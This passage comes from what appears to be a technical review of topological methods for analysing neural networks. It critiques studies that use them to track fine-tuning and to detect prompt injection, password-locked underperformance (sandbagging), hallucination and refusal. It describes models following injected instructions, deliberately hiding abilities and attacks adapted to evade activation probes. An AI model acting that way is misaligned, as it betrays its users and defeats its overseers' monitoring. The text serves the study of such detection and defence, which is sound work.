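Later studies disagree about how general the fall is. In *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) found that topological complexity often rose during training and did not fall with each layer. But they used a different measure of complexity, which the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes as the norm, or overall size, of a persistence landscape. A persistence landscape turns each bar into a tent-shaped function that is taller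 for longer bars. One wide loop can therefore add more to the norm than many narrow ones, whereas a Betti number counts them all equally. Larger activation vectors also raise the norm by themselves, unless the researcher rescales the distances first.

Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, tested whether the early fall in Betti numbers reflects a real change in topology. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a linear map plus a constant in each. It can change the topology of the data only by giving different inputs the same output, either because it flattens a region or because the outputs of two regions overlap. Beshkov used linear programming to find the overlaps, glued together the inputs that the network merges, and counted the holes in the result. This method doesn't require choosing a distance between activations.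 In one example, a network bent a line into a curve whose ends came close without touching. Ordinary persistent homology detected a loop, but the new method correctly found none.

Beshkov then repeated the experiments of Naitzat and colleagues with smaller samples. The Betti numbers again fell rapidly when measured with the original method, but they all fell more slowly with the new one. Beshkov concludes that the earlier figures probably reflected geometry. However, the new method examines only regions that contain data points and lie fairly close together, so it can miss some of the merging and make the fall look too slow, which would favour Beshkov's conclusion. It can also count an overlap with a place where no data would occur, which makes the fall look too fast.

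The simple topology at a network's output is less informative than how the network reaches it. Beshkov notes that a linear classifier can handle classes of any topology, as long as a flat boundary separates them. But training often pulls each class's activations towards their average, an effect known as neural collapse. A class that has collapsed into one clump has the Betti numbers of a single point, even though linear classification doesn't require such a simple topology.

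In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of simplification in predictive coding networks. These networks adjust their activations repeatedly to reduce the mismatch between neighbouring layers, and they can also run in reverse to reconstruct an input from a label. The team trained them on the nine disks and calculated the average layer at which pieces merged. For example, if there were 9 pieces at the input and 9, 5 and 1 after layers 1, 2 and 3, four would have merged at layer 2 and four at layer 3, giving an average of 2.5. Pieces merged an average of 3.6 layers later in the predictive coding networks than in ordinary networks of the same size.

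Here the topological measure does predict reconstruction error, with networks that merged pieces later making smaller errors (a correlation of −0.58). This makes sense, because a network cannot recover differences it has erased. However, wider networks also merged pieces later (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79), and extra width could improve reconstruction by itself. Shaw and colleagues measured distance by links between neighbours at a fixed scale, so Beshkov's objection applies to their results too.

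Naitzat and colleagues found that in networks with fewer layers, most of the simplification happened in the last ones, and they suggest that this is why complicated data need many layers. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) gives some theoretical support for the role of depth. It proves that the Betti numbers of the region a network assigns to one class can grow exponentially with the network's size if depth can grow too, but only polynomially if depth is fixed. This limits what a shallow network of moderate size can represent, but it doesn't show how simplification is distributed across a trained network's layers.

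### Neural persistence and the variance of weights

Researchers have also applied persistent homology to a network's weights instead of its activations. *Neural Persistence* (2018) treats each layer as a graph in which every input neuron has a link to every output neuron. It divides the absolute values of the weights by the largest one in the network, then adds links from the strongest to the weakest and records each link that joins two separate pieces. These links form a maximum spanning tree, the counterpart of the minimum spanning tree for distances. The layer's neural persistence is

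NP = (1 + Σ (1 − w)²)^(1/2)

where the sum runs over the weights w in the tree. The score for the whole network is the average over its layers.

In a layer with two inputs, two outputs and weights of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the tree has three links. These are always the three strongest, because three links between two inputs and two outputs cannot form a closed path. The score is √(1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.36) = 1.27, however the four weights are arranged. In a layer this small, the measure depends only on the sizes of the weights and not on which neurons they connect.

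In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) found much the same in real networks. They trained networks with one to four layers on three sets of small images. Among one-layer networks trained on the same data, the logarithm of the weights' variance explained about 99% of the differences in neural persistence. In the deeper networks, shuffling the weights within each layer detectably changed the first layer's neural persistence in 60 of 72 cases, but never a later layer's. So beyond the first layer, neural persistence contained almost no information about how the weights were arranged.

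The main practical use of neural persistence was to decide, without a separate set of test examples, when to stop training. When Girrbach and colleagues used the variance instead, training ran for two more epochs on average and accuracy on new data was slightly higher. They also designed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which scores each pair of input and output neurons by the weakest link on the strongest path between them. Unlike neural persistence, this measure did not follow the variance. It helped to detect corrupted images but was no better for deciding when to stop training.

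Other topological measures are close to simple counts by definition. In *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022) fine-tuned BERT to classify texts and drew a graph for each attention head, linking two tokens if the attention weight between them was above a threshold. They then gave a linear classifier only the numbers of pieces and loops in each of the 144 heads' graphs at six thresholds. The linear classifier nearly matched BERT's own classifier on grammar (81.1% against 82.0%) and film reviews (90.6% against 91.7%), and slightly beat it on spam (98.9% against 98.7%).

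This is impressive for a classifier that doesn't use the identity of the tokens. But in a graph without filled triangles, the number of loops equals the number of links minus the number of tokens plus the number of pieces. For texts of the same length, the two Betti numbers therefore contain the same information as the numbers of links and pieces. Kushnareva and colleagues compared their classifier only with BERT. Comparing it with a classifier given only the number of links, which measures how concentrated the attention is, would show whether topology contributed anything.

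### Following loops from layer to layer

Separate barcodes for two layers can't show whether a loop in one is the same loop as in the other. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, address this with zigzag persistence. At every layer of four language models, they linked the last-token activation of each prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Ordinary persistent homology needs a sequence that only grows, but between layers some links appear and others vanish. The zigzag method therefore inserts an extra complex between each pair of layers, containing only what both have in common:

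K₁ ⊇ K₁ ∩ K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂ ∩ K₃ ⊆ K₃ …

Each step now only removes or only adds, so holes can be matched across it. A bar in this barcode spans the layers from where a hole appears to where it vanishes, rather than a range of distances.

Such a graph is expected to contain loops. If each of 500 prompts has four links, the graph can have up to 2,000 links. A connected graph with that many links would have 1,501 independent loops before any triangles fill them. How long the loops last is more important than their presence, because it shows how long the prompts keep their relative positions.

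Gardinazzi and colleagues describe four phases across a model's layers. In the early layers, many short-lived loops form as the model quickly rearranges the prompts. Loops from the middle layers last longest. The layers after those make only small adjustments, and in the last two or three layers the prompts move again as the model prepares its output. Removing blocks of five layers gave results that fit these phases. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance, removing layers after the middle did little harm, and removing the last layers also reduced accuracy.

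They then used the loops to choose layers to remove permanently, cutting those where the average share of loops that persist across layers was within 10% of its maximum. They compared this with two simpler methods that measure how similar activations are before and after a block of layers. When told to remove the same number of layers, both simpler methods chose the same ones. These are the accuracies after removal, in percent:

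| Model | MMLU, zigzag | MMLU, similarity | HellaSwag, zigzag | HellaSwag, similarity | WinoGrande, zigzag | WinoGrande, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.4 | 44.0 | 44.7 | 42.8 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4 | 53.4 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | not tested | not tested | 31.4 | 35.0 | 55.7 | 58.1 |

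Zigzag persistence did better in five of the 11 comparisons and worse in three, with three ties. Its one large win, for Mistral on MMLU, still left accuracy well below the full model's 62.4%. The method has the advantage of deciding how many layers to remove. A closer comparison would be the share of each prompt's four nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next, which would measure the same rearrangement without topology.

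### Alignment fine-tuning

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed activation clouds over the course of alignment fine-tuning instead of through layers. This additional training is meant to make a model more helpful or less harmful. Three of their models, TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B and Mistral 7B, were base models, trained only to predict text. The fourth, Phi-3 mini 3.8B, could already follow instructions. The team trained each model on answers that people had preferred, once for helpfulness, once for harmlessness and once for both.

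At each checkpoint, they recorded the last-token activations for 250 prompts, computed barcodes for samples of 160, and measured how far the loop bars had moved since the previous checkpoint. They call this the topological velocity, vₜ. The concentration of change in early training is

C = (sum of vₜ over the first third of training) / (sum of vₜ over all of training).

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and objective, C was significantly higher than it was with the checkpoints in random order. The exception was Gemma trained for helpfulness (p = 0.12). With checkpoints saved every five steps, the velocity peaked within the first 20 steps in Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral.

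The random order is a good null model for testing when the change happens, but not what kind of change it is. Any measure of how far the activations move would pass this test if fine-tuning changes them quickly at first and then slowly.

Malhotra and colleagues also argue that barcodes reveal changes that don't show up in behaviour. In the base models, the rate of refusing harmful requests stayed at about 2% to 3%, while in Phi-3 it rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the objective. But they measured refusals on only 60 prompts, so 2% to 3% is one or two refusals, and a modest change could easily be missed. The change in the model's next-token probabilities, which is a more sensitive measure, did show a burst in the base models. In the nine cases they list, the topological velocity peaked at the same checkpoint as this measure four times and one checkpoint earlier five times. One checkpoint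 is the smallest difference they could detect, so the evidence that topology changes first is weak.

The barcodes also did not clearly differ between objectives during the early burst. The team repeated that part of training with three random seeds in each base model, and compared the differences between objectives with those between random groupings of the nine runs. The p-values were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998, so the objectives differed less than almost any random grouping did, as would happen if runs with the same seed resembled each other more than runs with the same objective. By the end of training, some features of the barcodes differed considerably between objectives. But the team trained each model to the end only once per objective, always with the same seed, so it is unclear whether those differences would recur with other seeds.

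### What is left for topology

Malhotra and colleagues also tracked the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points, to check whether simpler statistics would show the same thing. All three showed the early burst, so the main finding doesn't need persistent homology. After the burst, the movement of the centre and the change in variance in Gemma fell to their lowest level by about step 35, while the topological velocity stayed higher. Phi-3 showed a similar pattern. The team concludes that the barcodes contain information that the simpler statistics don't capture.

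That is true of these three statistics, but each is an average over the whole cloud. If each point keeps moving a little in its own direction, the averages hardly change, but the gaps between neighbouring points change, and the bars change with them. The clouds are also likely to contain many meaningless bars. A cloud of random Gaussian points with the same size and dimension had about 238 loops, and small movements of the points would shift the bars for all of these loops at once.

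The Gaussian cloud casts doubt on another of the team's measures, the persistence entropy of the 0-dimensional bars:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the length of bar i divided by the total length of all the bars. A sample of 160 points has 159 finite bars of this kind, so the entropy can be at most ln 159 = 5.07, when all the bars are equally long. The Gaussian cloud scored about 5.07, as expected in a space where distances are nearly equal, and the fine-tuned models scored close to it. The team reports that fine-tuning lowered the entropy in the base models and raised it in Phi-3, and describes this as compression and enrichment. Since these bars are the edges of the minimum spanning tree, the result means only that the gaps between neighbouring prompts became less even in the base models and more even in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues accept that this entropy is not informative alone and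 rely on 41 barcode statistics together, a set from earlier work on clean and attacked prompts.

That leaves the slower decline after the burst for topology to explain. A stricter null model would take random points with the same covariance as the activations and move each one as far as the corresponding activation moved between checkpoints. If the barcodes of these random points changed just as much, the decline would reflect ordinary movement. The activation barcodes could also be useful for forecasting behaviour, for example if those from early checkpoints predicted how often Phi-3 would later refuse harmful requests better than the distances between neighbouring prompts did.

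## Detecting safety-relevant states

Malhotra and colleagues followed alignment fine-tuning with 41 barcode statistics from an earlier study of attacks on language models. In that study, a classifier given only these statistics separated clean from attacked prompts without error. A reliable detector of this kind could warn developers that a model is following a third party's instructions, hiding an ability or making up an answer. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. The same doubt applies to topological methods, because describing a model's activations under attack is much easier than detecting an attack.

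### What a detector needs

A detector has to judge each input individually, because a developer must decide whether to answer each prompt or trust each response. It also has to raise few false alarms, since attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. In 100,000 prompts, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags 999 harmless prompts, so only 9% of its alarms are real.

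Many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. It doesn't depend on how rare attacks are or on the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe on a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts. But a threshold set to block 1% of ordinary instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark, and the probe missed all 300 prompts that attackers had adapted to evade detection. A second probe, on an earlier layer, was better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart (0.866) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), so it had largely learned to recognise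 topics.

Misleading wording can also cause probes to make errors. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified which capabilities a request calls for with 94% accuracy on ordinary test questions, but only 60% when the wording pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier that only counted words scored lower on both, at 83% and 39%. The probes had therefore learned more than vocabulary, although they still depended on it.

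A new method should also outperform a linear probe, which takes little compute and is often accurate. Researchers sometimes describe nonlinear probes as simple, though. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks of harmful content, where F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It concludes that the information is linearly separable. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one activation of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, has only 4,097. The scores therefore don't show that a linear probe would do as well.

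### Perfect classification of clouds

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main data set has over 62,000 prompts, each combining a user's request with a retrieved document. In the attacked prompts, the document contains an instruction that the user did not give. They also studied hidden underperformance in two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using versions fine-tuned to answer wrongly unless the prompt contains a password.

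In each of five layers per model, the team drew 64 samples from clean prompts and 64 from attacked ones, each containing 4,096 last-token activations. They computed a barcode of pieces and loops for each sample and summarised it in 41 numbers, such as the average death of the pieces, the number of loops and the entropy of the bar lengths. After removing numbers that largely duplicated others, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 70% of the samples. It classified all the remaining samples correctly in every model and layer.

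In the attacked samples, pieces merged at larger distances. There were usually fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression. But the number of loops followed no clear trend in Llama 3 70B, and it rose in the last layer of the smallest model.

For comparison, the team trained standard linear classifiers on single activations from Mistral 7B, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked prompts. These are the accuracies in percent:

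| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis | Linear support vector machine | Logistic regression | Barcode statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best linear method, linear discriminant analysis, finds the direction that best separates the two class averages relative to the spread within each class. The barcode statistics outperformed it by half a percentage point in one layer and matched it in the others. Their task was also much easier, because each barcode summarised 4,096 prompts from the same class, while the linear methods had to classify each prompt separately.

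### Why a cloud is easier than a prompt

Averaging over many prompts makes even tiny differences easy to detect. Suppose attacks raise some normally distributed property of an activation by 0.1 standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between the two class averages, the accuracy on a single prompt is

Φ(0.05) = 52%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of 4,096 independent prompts varies 64 times less, so the same difference is now 6.4 standard deviations, and the accuracy is

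Φ(3.2) = 99.9%.

A perfect score on clouds is therefore compatible with near-guessing on single prompts.

In the later layers of Mistral, samples of only 100 activations were classified perfectly, which suggests a larger difference. But by the same calculation, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations would give 99.9% accuracy on averages of 100 prompts and only 62% on single prompts. The linear results show that single prompts can be classified very well in this data set, but the barcode results add no evidence for this.

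The samples also overlap. If the 62,000 prompts divide equally between the classes, 64 samples of 4,096 use each prompt more than eight times on average, so almost every prompt in a test sample also appears in a training sample. Overlap can't explain the success with samples of 100, which would rarely share a prompt. But at both sample sizes, the experiment compares one pool of clean prompts with one pool of attacked prompts. Two pools of harmless prompts on different topics might be just as easy to separate.

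The most important statistic was the average death of the 0-dimensional bars, which ranked first in all five layers of Mistral. It equals the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, so it measures how far apart the activations are. Attacked prompts may be more varied because their documents contain extra tasks from several benchmarks. Adding equally varied but harmless tasks to the clean prompts would test this. Fay and colleagues also found much of the pattern with a simpler measure, the average cosine distance between activations after subtracting a baseline. By this measure, attacked prompts were usually more spread out in the deeper layers.

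The spacing signal was inconsistent for hidden underperformance. In Mistral's first layer, wider spacing indicated underperformance, but in the later layers it indicated normal performance. A warning rule learned from the injected instructions would therefore label the two conditions backwards in most of the layers tested. The number of loops was more consistent, and was lower during underperformance in nine of ten model-layer combinations. However, the two conditions also differ in whether the prompt contains the password, which could itself change the activations. Giving the same password to the original model would show how much of the difference comes from the password text.

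Fay and colleagues also examined attacks from a public contest, some of which were designed to evade a detector based on activations. The number of loops fell from 12 in the clean cloud to 4 in the attacked one. However, the attacked cloud was also smaller, with 50 bars for pieces compared with 64, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops. The average death of the pieces fell from 55.4 to 51.7, whereas it rose in the main experiment. The team attributes this fall to a few points that lie very close together and relies instead on the median, which rose from 56.1 to 58.9. Because the comparison used only one cloud of each kind, it is weak evidence that the pattern survives attempts to evade detection.

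### Description and auditing

Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods, such as probes, separate the prompts accurately, and say they aim to use barcodes to describe what differs between the two clouds. This aim is reasonable, and barcodes have a clear advantage for it because the number of loops or the change in spacing can be compared across models, while a probe's direction has no meaning in another model. But the team does not explain what the loops represent, so the description is still quite limited.

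Tests on clouds of activations could also be useful for auditing. A developer who receives a modified model could run it on several thousand trusted prompts and compare the activations with those of the original. Since the prompts would be identical, any difference would come from the model. Someone checking a collection of documents could likewise compare it with a trusted collection. Speed would matter less than in live monitoring. Computing one barcode of 4,096 activations took roughly 37 seconds on a data-centre GPU, which would be a serious obstacle to monitoring a model live.

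Such an audit would work best when most of the batch is affected. Suppose each attack shifts some property by two standard deviations, which gives 84% accuracy on single prompts. If only 1% of a batch of 4,096 prompts are attacks, the batch average moves by 0.02 standard deviations, and a verdict on the whole batch is about 74% accurate. That verdict also wouldn't identify which prompts are attacks. Fay and colleagues trained their classifier only on clouds that were entirely clean or entirely attacked, so their results don't show how it would handle a mixture.

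In another analysis, the team computed barcodes for single prompts. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they plotted each entry of the activation as a point, with its value in the first layer as one coordinate and its value in the next layer as the other. In Mistral, clean prompts had more total loop persistence than attacked ones in early layers and less after about layer 12. This difference disappeared when the team shuffled the entries. In Phi-3, clean prompts had more loop persistence throughout. These results are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, and the team does not report how often a single prompt's barcode reveals an attack.

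### Detecting false answers

Several other methods do give each answer its own score. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated the dimension around the activation at the last token of an answer. If Qⱼ is the distance to its j-th nearest neighbour among the activations for other answers, the basic estimate is

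m = (T − 1) / Σ ln(Q_T/Qⱼ)

where T is the number of neighbours and the sum runs from j = 1 to T − 1. They expected false answers to have a higher dimension because such answers mix the patterns of human text with those of the model's own text.

The experiments used Llama 2 and four sets of questions, with 2,000 answers from each. A refined version of the dimension estimate had an average AUROC of 0.746 for the 7B model and 0.764 for the 13B model. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.694 and 0.736. A classifier with several layers, trained on 3,000 labelled answers per data set, scored 0.614 and 0.618. The dimension estimate transferred fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.77 when the neighbours came from a different set of questions.

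The useful quantity may not be a local dimension. Detection was most accurate when the number of neighbours approached the size of the data set. With so many neighbours, the estimate is high for any answer that is about equally far from all the others, as an outlier would be. Distance from the average activation would be a simpler baseline. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, although they report similar results with other criteria. Vocabulary could also affect the estimate, since correct answers with similar endings may lie close together.

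Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, look for answers that the supplied text does not support. For one attention head, they treat each token as a point and set the distance between two tokens to one minus the attention weight between them. They set distances within the prompt to zero and add up the lengths of the 0-dimensional bars. This sum equals the total length of the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens.

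For example, if the first token of a two-token response has an attention weight of 0.6 on one prompt token, the link between them has length 0.4. If the second token has a weight of 0.3 on the first response token and at most 0.1 on any prompt token, its shortest link has length 0.7. The two lengths add up to 1.1, or 0.55 per response token. A high score means the response is loosely connected to the prompt.

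The team uses a small labelled set to choose up to ten heads and averages their scores. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B:

| Task | Attention-graph score | Maximum token entropy | Best of the eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (MS MARCO) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conversation (CoQA) | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
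| Very short summaries (XSum) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The method did well on questions but was no better than entropy on summaries. Its AUROC on these tasks ranged from 0.56 to 0.96 across all five models. None of the eight other methods was a linear probe trained on labelled activations.

Much of the signal seems to come from copying, since many of the chosen heads are among the model's strongest induction heads, also called copying heads. Averaging the four strongest copying heads, without using the labelled set, gave an AUROC on conversations of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.77 for Mistral. Replacing the score with the length of the full spanning tree, which includes distances within the prompt, made detection much worse, and worse than guessing on the long answers. The connection to the prompt therefore matters more than the shape of the whole graph. The paper also reports that a classifier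 trained on its score beat classifiers trained on conventional attention features, so the score may still be a good way to measure that connection.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes related detectors, including HalluZig, which follows attention graphs through the layers with zigzag persistence, and LapEigvals, which uses the graphs' eigenvalues. Simpler signals set a fairly high standard. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) used the entropy of the model's token probabilities to detect fabrications in four model families with an AUROC of 0.757, and response length alone reached 0.63. These figures come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but any topological detector should have to beat both signals on its own data.

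### Detecting unanswerable questions

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, tried to detect questions that are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory before the model answers. They treated the activations of all the tokens in a prompt as a point cloud and summarized its barcode with seven numbers. On AmbigQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions, a logistic regression on these numbers had an average F1 of 78.6% across eight models. A probe on seven selected neurons scored 75.5%, and the best prompting method scored 54.1%. On a harder task with nine classes, the barcode method scored 39.4% and the neuron probe scored 36.6%.

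The results behind these averages vary widely between models. On AmbigQA, the neuron probe scored higher than the barcode method in three of the eight models, by up to 5.7 points. It was also a weak baseline, because it used only seven neurons to match the seven barcode numbers, whereas those numbers are computed from the whole activation of every token. The main comparison does not include a linear probe on full activations.

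Prompt length could also explain part of the result. One of the seven numbers is the share of total bar length in the five longest 0-dimensional bars. If all bars were equally long, this would be 5/(T − 1) for a prompt of T tokens, or 50% for 11 tokens and 25% for 21. The barcodes' F1 on AmbigQA was nearly constant, between 78.0% and 79.3% in all eight models, while the neuron probe's ranged from 66.5% to 83.6%. This could mean that the barcodes capture something general about ambiguity, or that they mostly measure a property of the text that doesn't depend on the model. A classifier given only the number of tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

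### Steering with topology

Jiang and colleagues also used the seven numbers for steering. For each question, they looked up examples with similar barcodes, some where the model had acknowledged the problem and some where it had simply answered. They then added the difference between the two groups' average activations. The steered model asked for clarification, gave a warning or declined to answer on 51% of the questions it had previously handled badly, compared with 27% when steering was based on seven neurons.

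This could be a useful way to choose examples, but the comparison doesn't establish that topology is responsible. A closer baseline would choose the examples at random or by ordinary similarity between activations. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points for one model on AmbigQA. The test included only questions that needed such a response, so it doesn't measure how often steering makes a model avoid answering clear questions.

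Guérand and Nguyen (2026) applied barcodes to refusal in *Topological Steering*. The usual steering vector is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They suspected that refusal takes several forms, which a single average would blur together. They therefore reduced the activations to 32 principal components and looked for clusters of harmful prompts whose 0-dimensional bars were long and had no close match among the harmless prompts. They subtracted the average of nearby harmless prompts from the average of each cluster, then combined the results into one vector.

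In five of six models, the topological vector separated new harmful and harmless prompts barely better than the usual one. The separation score is the distance between the two class averages along the vector, divided by the standard deviation of all the points together, and it can't exceed 2 when the classes are the same size. The usual vector already scored between 1.95 and 1.98 in these models, and the topological vector scored only 0.001 to 0.018 higher.

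The exception was Gemma 2 9B, where the score rose from 0.50 to 1.25. But for each model, Guérand and Nguyen chose the layer with the largest gain and reported the gain on the same held-out prompts they had used to choose it. This favours layers where the usual vector works badly. That vector may work much better in another layer of Gemma, so a fair comparison would let each method use its own best layer.

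With the vector applied, one safety classifier marked 69% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, up from 51%, and a second marked 3%, up from 1%. Guérand and Nguyen describe the intervention as pushing the model towards refusal, so this change is in the wrong direction. They compared the intervention only with no steering and acknowledge that specialised geometric methods may perform better.

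### One direction, several directions or a curve

The high scores of the usual vector show that one direction is enough to separate these harmful and harmless prompts, but refusal may still occupy more than one. For example, if harmless prompts lie at (0, 0) and two kinds of harmful prompts lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first coordinate separates harmful from harmless perfectly, while the second distinguishes the two harmful kinds. Researchers could check for such structure by removing the first direction and training a new probe on what remains.

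Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal depends on low-dimensional directions, including a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues whose title attributes refusal to a single direction. They also cite evidence that a direction for unanswerable questions can be used to detect and control whether a model declines to answer. Yin and colleagues warn that the truth direction can vary with the task, the layer and the style of prompt. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) frames detecting deception under new conditions as choosing a subspace. A subspace may have several dimensions, but it is flat, so a linear probe can read it.

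Fay and colleagues took the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation and divided the variance outside their leading direction by the variance along it. In the middle layers of a Llama 3 model, this ratio was higher than for clean prompts when the model carried out or ignored an injected instruction, and lower when it refused. Activations therefore seem to vary in fewer directions when the model refuses. The team chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and attacked prompts, so the size of the effect is probably exaggerated.

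None of these representations resembles the circles and curves found for weekdays or character counts. Those concepts have many values in a known order, while refusal is mostly a choice between two responses. There can be many kinds of harm or deception, but they have no obvious order and don't form a cycle. This may be why a single direction can work for refusal even though single features steer poorly for concepts with many values.

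Some safety-relevant states vary by degree, such as how confident a model is, how severe a harm would be, or how strongly a model suspects that it is being tested. Confidence is the most promising candidate because Bhalla and colleagues seem to have found a shape for scientific uncertainty. None of the studies above examines awareness of being tested. To look for a curve for this awareness, researchers could write prompts with gradually stronger signs of a test, fix their order in advance, and check whether the activations follow that order and whether moving along the curve changes the model's behaviour.

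Detecting the state may not require finding such a curve, even if one exists, just as a linear probe could read Haiku's character count without revealing the curve that represents the count.
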